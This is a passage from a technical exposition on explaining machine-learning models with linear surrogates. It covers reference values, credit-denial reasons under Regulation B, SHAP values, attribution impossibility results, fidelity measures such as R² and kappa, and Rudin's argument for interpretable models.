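An attribute with several categories has one regression column for each category except one, which is omitted. Suppose a house-price surrogate adds nothing for a flat, $20,000 for a terraced house and $100,000 for a villa, and these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of sales. The average addition is $26,000, so the contributions are −$26,000, −$6,000 and +$74,000. Omitting villas instead of flats would change both factors and the contributions of the separate columns, but not these three totals. For a flat, the terraced and villa columns contribute −$6,000 and −$20,000 if flats are omitted, while the flat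 and terraced columns contribute −$50,000 and +$24,000 if villas are omitted. A designer should add up the columns' contributions and show one row for the whole attribute.

Skewed attributes raise a different problem, because a value can be higher than most of the others and still be below average. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 360 thousand dollars, the average is 100 thousand. The person on 50 thousand earns more than three of the others but is far below average, so if the factor for income is positive, their income contribution is negative. Carbon monoxide in Beijing has a long upper tail, so it probably has the same problem.

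The median is an obvious substitute. In fact any reference values will do, provided that the constant changes with them:

$$\text{new constant} = \text{average term} + \sum_r \text{factor}_r \times (\text{reference}_r - \text{average}_r)$$

The choice of reference doesn't affect how faithful a surrogate is, because it doesn't change the surrogate's estimates. If a designer measured carbon monoxide from 2,000 instead of 2,668, its contribution in the worked case would rise from 148 to about 172 and the constant would fall from 199 to about 175, so the estimate would still be 364 and the gap would still be −13.

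Unlike medians, averages make the constant equal the mean prediction and each attribute's contributions average zero over the dataset. I would be inclined to use medians only for badly skewed attributes that readers know well, such as income, where "above average" suggests "more than most people".

### Choosing reasons for a credit denial

Lenders were comparing applicants with averages in this way before the idea was applied to neural networks. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must state specific reasons or disclose the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to choose the reasons when the decision rests on a score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, taken either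 over applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or over all applicants. The commentary requires neither method and accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

If points rise in a straight line with an attribute, the average number of points equals the points at the attribute's average value. The shortfall is then the absolute value of the factor times the deviation, and the commentary's methods are the same as the one in this section, applied with two different reference groups. If points depend on brackets or follow a curve, the lender has to average the points themselves.

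The choice of reference value can change the explanation. Suppose a score adds 3 points per year of credit history, and subtracts 1 point per percentage point of available credit in use and 15 points per late payment. A rejected applicant has 5 years of history, uses 60% of the available credit and has paid late twice. Each cell below gives the reference value and the applicant's shortfall from it.

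| Attribute | All applicants | Applicants who barely pass | Best scored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 13 years: **24** | 9 years: 12 | 20 years: 45 |
| Share of credit in use | 40%: 20 | 50%: 10 | 0%: **60** |
| Late payments | 0.8: 18 | 0.5: **22.5** | 0: 30 |
| Total shortfall | 62 | 44.5 | 135 |

Each column puts a different attribute first, although the applicant and the score are the same. The middle column seems the most relevant to someone who wants to know why they were refused, because it compares them with accepted applicants. The first column explains why their score is unusually low.

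The last column follows an industry convention. Turner and McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, a paper from the credit bureau Equifax, describe "points below max" as the standard formula for logistic regression scores. It subtracts the points an applicant received for an attribute from the maximum they could have received. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, also call it common to compare applicants with values at or near the maximum, though they consider a percentile such as the median arguably more reasonable. They suggest that the best reference from the applicant's point of view is the nearest point at which the lender would have approved the loan, since it shows the smallest sufficient change. But the approval boundary is itself an estimate, and a reference that differs for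 every applicant is hard to explain to customers. Choosing the nearest point also assumes that people can change all their attributes equally easily, so a lender might search only among attributes that applicants can change.

Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar reversal in simulated credit records scored by gradient-boosted trees. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and had used 53% of their available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the difference in scores. They then restricted the comparison to passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who had used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and found that credit use contributed most.

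Correlated attributes also complicate the ranking. A score may count payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late separately, so the points lost for a poor payment history are split between several attributes. Turner and McBurnett argue that this pushes an isolated attribute, such as the age of the oldest account, too far up the list. They propose grouping related attributes and adding up the points lost in each group. In their small simulation of two highly correlated attributes, the first attribute's coefficient ranged from −0.45 to 0.64 over five samples of 5,000 rows, but the sum of the two standardised coefficients stayed between 0.15 and 0.19. Adding contributions within a group makes just as much sense for a surrogate, because correlation also makes its factors unstable.

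A lender should be more careful about using a surrogate to find the reasons. The CFPB's commentary says the reasons must describe attributes the lender actually scored and include every principal one. As the earlier example with the column *z* showed, a surrogate can give a large factor to an attribute the model doesn't use, and that attribute could then appear in the letter to the applicant.

Recent federal changes do not seem to have affected the methods for choosing denial reasons. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on denial notices, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A rule of April 2026 removed the test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B and narrowed its provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The GAO, the US Congress's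 audit office, gives July 21, 2026 as the rule's effective date. Another rule, in May, dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders report on small-business loans, which is separate from what they tell applicants. Two organisations sued on October 29 because three protections in the regulation had been eliminated or narrowed, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). In a paper from the same month, Sudjianto and Burakov still describe both comparison groups as methods under the commentary.

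### Clinical risk equations

Medicine has a related convention. Many equations for the ten-year risk of heart disease come from a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, and researchers often publish them in centred form:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\exp\left(\sum_r \text{factor}_r \times (\text{value}_r - \text{average}_r)\right)}$$

Here *S* is the probability that a person with average values on every attribute stays free of the disease for ten years. If *S* is 0.95 and a patient's contributions add up to 0.69, the exponent is about 2 and the risk is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%.

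*S* takes the place of the average term and describes the average case, meaning a person whose attributes are all average. The average risk in the population generally differs from that person's risk, because the exponential and the power are both curved. In a least-squares surrogate, by contrast, the constant is the average output over people.

The centred form also makes it easy to adapt an equation to another country, by keeping the factors and replacing the averages and *S* with local figures. Both have to change together, because updating only the averages would shift every patient's risk. Updating the averages on an explanation screen without updating the constant would have the same effect.

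### The contributions as Shapley values

For a linear model, the Shapley value from game theory also gives factor times deviation. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, explain how the SHAP method applies it to predictions, with the attributes as the players. All attributes start at their reference values, and one switches them one at a time to their values in the case at hand. Each attribute's share is the change in the prediction when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction for the case and the prediction for the reference. With several reference cases, SHAP averages the results.

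In a linear model, switching attribute *r* changes the prediction by factor × (value − reference) no matter which attributes have already switched. Every order gives the same answer, so averaging over orders does nothing. Averaging over all the rows as references then replaces the reference value with the attribute's average:

$$\phi_r = \text{factor}_r \times (\text{value}_r - \text{average}_r)$$

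The SHAP software documentation gives this formula for linear models when the user treats the attributes as independent, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states the same result. The contributions on the Beijing screen are therefore exact Shapley values of the surrogate, not of the neural network.

The treatment just described is *interventional*, because it changes one attribute and leaves the others where they are, even if the combination never occurs. The *conditional* treatment instead fills in the missing attributes with what one would expect given the known ones. Take two attributes with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose that the expected value of each is a linear function of the other. Write *d* for a deviation and *w* for a factor. Knowing only the first attribute, one expects a deviation of ρ*d*₁ in the second,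 and averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = w_1 d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(w_2 d_1 - w_1 d_2)$$

The second attribute's value changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stays the same. If the model doesn't use the first attribute, then *w*₁ = 0 and that attribute's interventional value is zero, but its conditional value is ½ρ*w*₂*d*₁. With ρ = 0.8, *w*₂ = 10 and both deviations equal to 1, the unused attribute gets 4 of the 10 units. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) treats this as a drawback of the conditional approach. It also shows the drawback of the interventional approach, which evaluates the model on combinations of attribute values far from its training data, some of them physically impossible.

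Specialists disagree about which to use. According to the review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose because conditional ones treat association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because of the implausible combinations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. In its experiments, interventional values were the better guide to changing a model's prediction. Conditional values recovered more of the truly relevant attributes in gene-activity data when the model was sparse, meaning it used only a few of many correlated attributes. Interventional values also recovered more of them when the model spread its weight over correlated attributes.

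I think the interventional version is clearly better for a surrogate that people are meant to calculate with. Implausible combinations do no harm at this stage, because the calculation needs only the factors and the averages. In the conditional version, one attribute's contribution depends on the value of another, so the reader has no fixed factor to multiply by.

### Applying SHAP to the model itself

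An analyst can skip the surrogate and compute SHAP values for the neural network or random forest directly. These contributions add up exactly to the model's own prediction but, unlike the surrogate, don't provide a rule that can be applied to the next case.

Suppose a model gives a 50-year-old non-smoker a risk of 10%. Each further year adds 0.2 percentage points for non-smokers and 0.6 for smokers, and smoking at age 50 adds 5 points. The model therefore predicts 21% for a 60-year-old smoker. With the 50-year-old non-smoker as the reference, changing age first adds 2 points and changing it second adds 6, so age gets the average, 4 points, and smoking gets the remaining 7. Added to the reference's 10%, these contributions equal the 21% prediction exactly.

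A reader might infer that each additional ten years of age adds 4 points. But the model adds only 2 points for a 60-year-old non-smoker, and 4 for a 70-year-old non-smoker, where the inferred rule would give 8. The explanation was right about one person but didn't show how age affects the model's output in general. A linear surrogate would use a single factor for age, between 0.2 and 0.6 for most mixes of patients. A reader could apply that factor to any patient, but the result would be somewhat wrong for nearly all of them.

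SHAP values for a black box also take more computation. Five attributes have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of switched and unswitched values for each reference case, and twenty have more than a million, so software has to approximate the SHAP values. Herren and Hahn cite evidence that professional data scientists misinterpret them.

### What attributions reveal about the model's behaviour

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a higher credit score would lower the predicted risk of default. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a broad class of methods, including SHAP, cannot reliably answer such questions.

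Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A *complete* method gives contributions that sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference cases. A *linear* method treats each attribute separately whenever the model has no interactions, though the model itself can be nonlinear. The user must choose, using only the attributions, between two hypotheses about how the model responds to an attribute near a given case, for example that its prediction rises or that it falls. According to the theorem, the worst-case probability of choosing correctly when the first hypothesis is true and the corresponding probability for the second add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss achieves.

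The proof is simple for a single attribute. Completeness requires the attribution to equal *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the reference cases. Raising or lowering the model's output far from *x* changes that average, so the attribution can take any value even though the model is unchanged near *x*. A model that rises around *x* and one that falls there can therefore receive the same attribution.

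The argument requires that the attribute vary over an interval around the case, that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to include models that behave arbitrarily outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not. For linear models the attributions give the right answer, because dividing a contribution by the attribute's deviation from its average recovers the factor. The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee over all models in the class, so SHAP might still do well on the models people actually train.

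Two further results cast doubt on that hope. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for the simple curves *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves, under a mild condition on the reference cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower an attribute and whether the model responded to it. The model's gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

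A linear surrogate avoids the theorem only when its contributions are used to explain the surrogate itself, whose behaviour they describe exactly. Its factors also depend on the model's predictions far from the case being explained, so, like SHAP values, they can have the wrong sign for the model's behaviour near that case.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find the correct answers in their experiments, they made 20 copies of each case and varied one attribute by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Checking all five attributes in the Beijing table this way would take 100 runs of the network per case.

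## Measuring how closely the surrogate follows the model

Checking a surrogate against its model takes one run of the model per case. The analyst computes the gap between the two outputs for many cases and summarises the gaps in a few numbers. The choice of summary matters because the same gaps can look harmless under one summary and alarming under another.

### Five summaries of the same gaps

The table gives invented disease risks, in per cent, for ten patients outside the data used for training and fitting.

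| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 35 | 70 |
| Surrogate's estimate | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 21 | 19 | 39 | 50 |
| Gap | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 4 | −20 |

The *mean absolute gap* is the average of the gaps, ignoring their signs, and here it is 3.9 percentage points. It is the easiest summary to explain to users because it has the same unit as the prediction. But nine of the ten gaps are 4 points or less and one is 20, and the mean would be the same if all ten were 3.9 points.

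The *root mean squared gap* is the square root of the average squared gap, here 6.7 points. Patient J accounts for 89% of the sum of squared gaps, and without J the value would be 2.3 points. For gaps with a bell-shaped distribution, the root mean squared gap is about 1.25 times the mean absolute gap. The ratio here is 1.7, which suggests a few large misses.

*R²* compares the gaps with the spread of the model's predictions:

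$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap}}{\text{variance of the model's predictions}}$$

For the ten patients, R² is 1 − 44.9/351.8, or 0.87. R² has no unit, so an analyst can compare a surrogate for disease risk with one for air pollution. Its drawback is that it depends on how much the model's predictions vary. If a pollution surrogate has a root mean squared gap of 20 micrograms over the whole year and the predictions have a standard deviation of 60, R² is 0.89. If the gap is the same in summer but the standard deviation is 30, R² for the summer is 0.56.

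The *largest gap* is patient J's, at −20 points. This measure is a poor basis for comparing surrogates, because a larger sample will tend to include a worse case. A high percentile, such as the gap that 95% of cases stay within, is more stable. The cases with the largest gaps are still worth listing, since they are the obvious place to start looking for what the factors miss.

The last summary is *agreement on a decision*. If a clinic offers further tests to patients with a risk above 20%, the model selects H, I and J, while the surrogate selects G, I and J, so they agree on eight of the ten patients. Both disagreements come from gaps of only 3 points. J's gap of 20 points does not change the decision because both values are far above the threshold.

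Simple agreement is misleading when a model selects few cases. If the model selects 5% of patients, a surrogate that selects nobody agrees with it 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value this difference could have. Kappa is 0 for the surrogate that selects nobody, and (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52 for the ten patients.

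Biloš and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out cases before they accepted a simple rule as a faithful description of a tabular foundation model. They also required a correlation of at least 0.85 between the two sets of probabilities, and an accuracy within three percentage points of the model's. Neither correlation nor similar accuracy would be enough alone. A surrogate whose estimates are always half the model's predictions has a correlation of 1 with them. A model and a surrogate that are each right in about 85% of cases, but make their mistakes on different ones, disagree on about 30%.

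Papers use the word "fidelity" for different measures, so published values need some care. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) defines global fidelity as the mean squared gap. *ExplainReduce* (2025) also uses an average loss, and acknowledges the paradox that lower fidelity is then better. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which covers rules for financial decisions such as predicting credit-card default, uses Kendall's tau-b, which measures how closely two scores agree on the order of cases. A fidelity of 0 therefore means a perfect match in the first two papers but unrelated orderings in the third. Rank agreement suits a lender that accepts the best-scoring applicants up to a quota, but it cannot detect that every estimate is too high.

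### Converting R² into a typical miss

Rearranging the formula for R² gives the root mean squared gap in standard deviations of the model's predictions:

$$\frac{\text{root mean squared gap}}{\text{standard deviation of predictions}} = \sqrt{1-R^2}$$

A surrogate that always gave the average prediction would have a typical miss of one standard deviation. The table shows how much smaller the typical miss is at several values of R². The last two columns assume a least-squares surrogate and bell-shaped predictions and estimates, so they are only a rough guide for real data.

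| R² | Typical miss, in standard deviations | Cases that model and surrogate put on opposite sides of the average | Cases the surrogate puts at least 2 standard deviations above average (model: 2.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.72 | 0.53 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 0.89 | 0.33 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.17 | 6% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 3% | 2.2% |

R² makes a surrogate seem more faithful than it is. A surrogate with an R² of 0.50 has a typical error only 29% smaller than if it always predicted the model's average, and halving the error requires an R² of 0.75. If a model's predictions have a standard deviation of 100 micrograms, a surrogate with an R² of 0.89 is typically off by 33 micrograms.

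The last column reflects how least squares keeps the surrogate's estimates closer to the average than the model's predictions. The estimates' variance is R² times that of the predictions, so at an R² of 0.72 their standard deviation is 85% of the model's. The effect is strongest for extreme cases, which are often the ones people care about most. The surrogate with an R² of 0.72 would identify fewer than half as many very high risks as the model does.

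### Which cases to measure on

A surrogate's R² on the cases used to fit it can overstate how closely it follows the model. Even if *k* attributes have nothing to do with the model's predictions, a least-squares fit to *n* cases has an average R² of about *k*/(*n* − 1) on those cases. With five attributes, that is 0.25 for 21 cases but only 0.001 for 5,000. R² will therefore drop little on new cases for a surrogate with a handful of factors and thousands of rows, but could drop a lot for one with a hundred terms. *SAILS* (2026) reports scores of 0.999 or higher for flexible surrogates on the cases used to fit them, and warns that such scores cannot detect overfitting.

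The test cases should be new to the model as well. A random forest's predictions for its own training rows lean towards the outcomes in those rows, including the noise, so a test on them would measure behaviour that users will never encounter.

Testing on later cases is stricter than splitting the table at random, because it also covers changes over time. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, did this with a trial of stroke patients. They trained the models and fitted a surrogate to each on patients who joined the trial up to March 1995, then measured the gaps between each surrogate and its model on 7,686 patients who joined afterwards.

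The surrogate's R² can also differ between groups of cases. In Eshbaugh's California housing example, it was about 0.65 for districts in the middle of the income range and only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear among the poorest. That may be right, but R² alone doesn't establish it. If the network's predictions for the poorest tenth had about half the variance of those in the middle, gaps of the same size between surrogate and network would produce the same drop. Reporting the root mean squared gap for each group would show whether the gaps are larger for the poorest tenth.

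A surrogate that matches the model on real rows may also be wrong about what would happen if one attribute changed. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization* therefore uses a second measure, neighbourhood fidelity, which is the average squared gap between surrogate and model on slightly altered copies of each case. The earlier surrogate with the column *z* reproduced its rows perfectly but would do badly on such copies, because the model ignores *z*. A published R² is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the cases used to calculate it.

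### Faithfulness in the health and pollution study

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of linear surrogates for eight predictions from six neural networks. Their health data were a roughly balanced sample of 3,310 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) for 2005 to 2015. One network predicted both diabetes and heart disease from age, high blood pressure, chest pain, body mass index, average blood sugar and whether a relative has diabetes. Two other networks left out chest pain, and one of these also replaced blood pressure and body mass index with weight and height.

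The pollution data were hourly measurements from several sites in Beijing. The network in the worked example used four gases and wind speed to predict PM2.5 and PM10. Two other networks used air pressure or temperature instead of ozone.

Wang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The figures below are averages over the five tests. Accuracy is the percentage of people classified correctly. The linear models in the last column were trained on the true outcomes instead of the network's predictions.

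| Prediction | Network against outcomes | Surrogate against network (R²) | Linear model against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 83.1% | 0.72 | 79.7% |
| Heart disease | 74.3% | 0.74 | 73.9% |
| Health risk, with body mass index | 83.3% | 0.70 | 79.4% |
| Health risk, with weight and height | 83.3% | 0.69 | 77.4% |
| PM2.5, with ozone | R² 0.76 | 0.89 | R² 0.67 |
| PM10, with ozone | R² 0.72 | 0.89 | R² 0.63 |
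| PM2.5, with pressure | R² 0.74 | 0.97 | R² 0.68 |
| PM2.5, with temperature | R² 0.73 | 0.99 | R² 0.67 |

The surrogates' R² had a standard deviation of 0.03 or less across the five tests. The difference between diabetes and heart disease is within that range, but the differences between 0.74, 0.89 and 0.97 are much larger. The diabetes surrogate is typically off by 0.53 standard deviations, and the temperature network's surrogate by 0.10. The same method can therefore give explanations that differ fivefold in precision, even within one study, and only the gap on the explanation screen would alert a reader to this.

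The folds may make the pollution networks look somewhat more accurate than they are. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so if the folds consisted of random hours, the training data would have contained near-copies of each test hour. This would raise the measured accuracy of a network much more than that of a surrogate with five factors.

Wang and colleagues also fitted the surrogates in related pairs, with a penalty on the differences between their factors. This lowered R² by at most 0.01, so making two explanations easier to learn together did not make them noticeably less faithful.

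The values for the health data are probably lower partly because a straight line cannot follow the logistic curve near 0 and 1. As a rough calculation, suppose that a network's log-odds are an exact linear function of the attributes with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, and that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. A straight-line fit to the probabilities would then have an R² of about 0.89 for a network with 83.1% accuracy and about 0.96 for one with 74.3%. The measured values of 0.72 and 0.74 are much lower, so the rest of the shortfall must come from curves and interactions in the log-odds, or from probabilities more extreme than the networks' accuracy justifies.

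Blood sugar could plausibly produce such a curve for diabetes. Doctors diagnose the disease when average blood sugar reaches a set level, so a good network's predicted risk should rise steeply around that level and be much flatter elsewhere. A single factor for blood sugar has to average over the steep and flat parts.

The appendix with these results does not explain why replacing ozone with pressure or temperature raised R² from 0.89 to 0.97 or more. The reason may be that ozone's relationship with other pollutants changes with the season. On sunny summer days, ozone and fine particles can build up together, but in winter ozone is often low when traffic fumes are thick, so no single factor for ozone fits both seasons. Refitting the surrogate separately for summer and winter would be a quick test.

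### Other surrogates measured in 2025 and 2026

Liu and Yang tested a surrogate for models that predicted death and "death or dependency" six months after a stroke from 25 attributes. The surrogate, fitted to the models' log-odds, had 42 terms, including two interactions and curves for the three continuous attributes. In later patients, its average R² was 0.925 for neural networks and 0.948 for gradient-boosted trees. The mean absolute difference between the surrogate and the networks was 0.30 in log-odds, which is about 7 percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk and 1.6 points for a patient with a 5% risk.

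These values are much higher than those for the NHANES networks, but the surrogate was much longer and worked on log-odds. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, wrote surrogates with a median of 128 terms and raised the average over all the models from 0.959 to 0.976. Liu and Yang say that a clinician could not read such a surrogate at a glance.

Their study also shows that a surrogate can have a high R² and still fail to fully capture a serious flaw in the model. They planted a flaw in 24 of the 32 models. In some of these, the flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a group of 6% to 13% of patients, enough to reduce a risk of 50% to 27%. The 42 terms could represent such a group only partly, if at all, yet R² was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression in the study, flawed or not. R² is calculated over all patients, so an error that is serious for one patient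 in ten may barely change it.

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to random forests on seven public tables, keeping only the attributes with the largest average SHAP values. The first column of figures gives R² on the cases used for fitting, with forests trained on the real outcomes. The second gives R² on held-out cases, with forests trained on artificial outcomes generated from the same attributes by a formula containing curves and interactions. The last column gives the average change in the whole set of factors when the surrogate for the real outcomes was refitted to resampled cases.

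| Table | R², real outcomes | R², artificial outcomes | Change in factors after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.98 | 0.07 | 1% |
| Air quality | 0.96 | 0.86 | 7% |
| Energy efficiency | 0.93 | 0.63 | 12% |
| California housing | 0.78 | 0.22 | 65% |
| Airfoil noise | 0.63 | 0.86 | 8% |
| Concrete strength | 0.60 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Bike sharing | 0.40 | 0.72 | 13% |

The power plant has the highest R² in one column and the lowest in the other, although the attributes are the same. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the attributes alone whether a linear surrogate will work, because that also depends on what the model has learned to predict. The artificial value for California housing is an average over 30 repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.96. Since R² cannot exceed 1, some repetitions must have had values well below zero, meaning the surrogate did worse than always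 giving the average prediction.

The last column matters to anyone who reads individual factors. The California surrogate reproduced more than three quarters of the variance, but its factors changed by about two thirds of their overall size from one resample to the next. The bike-sharing surrogate was much less faithful, but its factors were far more stable. Kim and colleagues prove that even an R² of 1 does not guarantee stability, because weight can shift between strongly correlated attributes with hardly any effect on the estimates.

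A surrogate that uses curves instead of straight lines can still fail to match the model closely. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* rebuilt the predictions of four kinds of model on 13 tables by adding up one curve per attribute. The best curves, which came from SHAP values, had an average held-out R² of 0.82. Much of the unexplained variance is probably due to interactions between attributes, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent.

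*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade essays. Small linear combinations of measurable text features followed the grading model less closely than a random forest fitted to such features, and even the forest failed to reproduce between 5% and 19% of the variance. Fitting a forest alongside the linear surrogate is an easy check when an explanation omits some of the model's attributes. If the forest does much better, the problem is the surrogate's linear form. If both do badly, the explanation probably lacks an attribute that the model relies on.

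### Linear models trained on the true outcomes

The last column of the table for Wang and colleagues helps in judging whether the networks were worth using instead of linear models. For heart disease, the linear model classified 73.9% of people correctly and the network 74.3%, a difference of four per thousand people that is well within the variation between folds. For diabetes, the network classified 34 more people per thousand correctly, so the linear model made about a fifth more mistakes. For PM2.5, the linear model's typical prediction error was about 17% larger than the network's.

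On the heart disease data, the network classified people no more accurately than the linear model, yet a linear surrogate still missed about a quarter of the variance in the network's predictions. The network's curves and interactions made it harder to explain and added almost nothing to its accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each prediction falls, so the network may still have given better probabilities.

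For the pollution networks, a short derivation connects the columns of the table. As an earlier section showed, a surrogate and a linear model trained on outcomes have the same factors if the network's errors have no linear trend in any attribute. Suppose also that the network is calibrated, meaning that among cases with a given prediction, the outcomes average out to that prediction. The variance of its predictions is then R²<sub>network</sub> times the variance of the outcomes, and the variance of the surrogate's estimates is R²<sub>surrogate</sub> times the variance of the predictions. It follows that

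$$R^2_{\text{linear}} = R^2_{\text{network}} \times R^2_{\text{surrogate}}$$

For PM2.5 with ozone, the product is 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68, and the reported value is 0.67. For PM10, the product is 0.64 and the reported value is 0.63. The agreement suggests that these two predictions were close to calibrated.

The temperature network is an exception. The product is 0.72, but the linear model reached only 0.67. If a straight-line formula matches a network almost perfectly, a linear model trained on the outcomes should predict about as well as the network. The appendix does not explain the difference. The optimiser may have stopped before reaching the best linear model, and an ordinary least-squares fit would show whether it did.

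The formula implies that the accuracy a calibrated network gains over a linear model equals R²<sub>network</sub> × (1 − R²<sub>surrogate</sub>), which is the part of its predictions that the surrogate does not reproduce. For PM2.5 this is 0.08, close to the reported advantage of 0.09. A person who estimates pollution with the factors therefore does no better than someone with a plain linear model. Getting the extra accuracy requires using the network's own prediction, because the explanation leaves out the part that improves on the linear model.

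### Rudin's argument and the reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which she co-wrote, applies this view to credit.

The argument for readable models rests on two claims. The first is that an explanation constructed after the fact can differ from the calculation that decided the case. A rejected applicant is owed the real reasons, but a surrogate with an R² of 0.89 explains a somewhat different score. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation. The second claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. If both claims are true, a lender that explains a black box accepts unfaithful explanations without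 gaining accuracy.

For the first claim, they describe a customer whose credit report describes low credit usage as good but says that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. They say these messages seem contradictory because the customer can't tell whether to use more credit or less. The example is weaker than it looks, because a person can open another account and still use little of the available credit, so both pieces of advice could be correct. The customer isn't told how much weight each attribute has in the score, which a linear surrogate would approximate.

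Their evidence for the second claim is stronger. They used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 attributes, to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Their model divides each attribute into ranges and assigns points to each range. It combines the points into ten partial risk scores, for example for late payments or length of credit history, then takes their weighted sum. Where an attribute was known to raise or lower risk, they also forced the predicted risk to move only in that direction. In ten-fold cross-validation, the model classified 73.8% of borrowers correctly, compared with 73.1% for the best neural network and 73.2% for the best boosted trees.

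Most of the improvement came from cutting the attributes into ranges. Logistic regression scored 69.9% on the original attributes, and no neural network did better on the same attributes. With ranges, logistic regression scored 73.1%. The readable model thus matched the black boxes because of good data preparation, which takes time and skill. The model is also more complex than a table of factors and deviations. A reader can follow every step on an interactive screen but would struggle to keep the whole model in mind.

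The stroke models of Liu and Yang also support Rudin. In later patients, logistic regression with curves for three attributes had a C statistic (the same measure as AUC) of 0.794 for both outcomes, while the neural networks had 0.791 and 0.789. A hospital would gain nothing by choosing the network and would then have to approximate it to explain it.

One can reply to Rudin that accuracy does suffer in other cases, such as diabetes, PM2.5 and Eshbaugh's insurance costs. Wang and colleagues take their results as a reason to use neural networks and explain them. A screening programme that makes a fifth more mistakes also harms people, even if its explanations are perfectly faithful.

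But these comparisons are between a network and linear models, and Rudin's readable models are more flexible than that. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* suggests how much the added flexibility matters. On its classification tables, a linear model's average AUC was 0.034 below that of the black boxes, and a model with one curve per attribute recovered half of that loss. A fair test of Rudin's claim for diabetes or PM2.5 would need a model of that kind, and Wang and colleagues do not report one.

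The same paper also points out that when attributes are independent, explaining a black box with one curve per attribute loses the same interactions as fitting an additive model. The black box can still use those interactions to predict, so keeping it makes sense if they improve its predictions enough to justify an explanation that omits them. For heart disease in the NHANES data, they don't seem to. For PM2.5, the choice depends on whether users mainly want the prediction or mainly want to understand it.

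Many people who need an explanation can't choose the model. A patient can't replace the hospital's software, and as Liu and Yang note, outsiders can often reach a commercial model only through an interface that returns predictions. Outsiders can still fit a surrogate to those predictions and measure how far its predictions differ from the model's, if the owner allows enough queries.

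## Where a single set of factors goes wrong

Patient J in the table of ten had a gap of −20 points, while the others had gaps of 4 points or less. The cause of such a large gap can usually be found. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, and the surrogate uses all of the model's attributes, the gap depends only on those attributes. Plotting the gap against the right attribute often reveals the cause.

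### Flattening and other curves

Many risk models turn a score into a probability with the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to such a model's predictions for five patients. The average term is 0.5 and the factor is 0.134 per point of score.

| Score | Model's prediction | Surrogate's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
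| −2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
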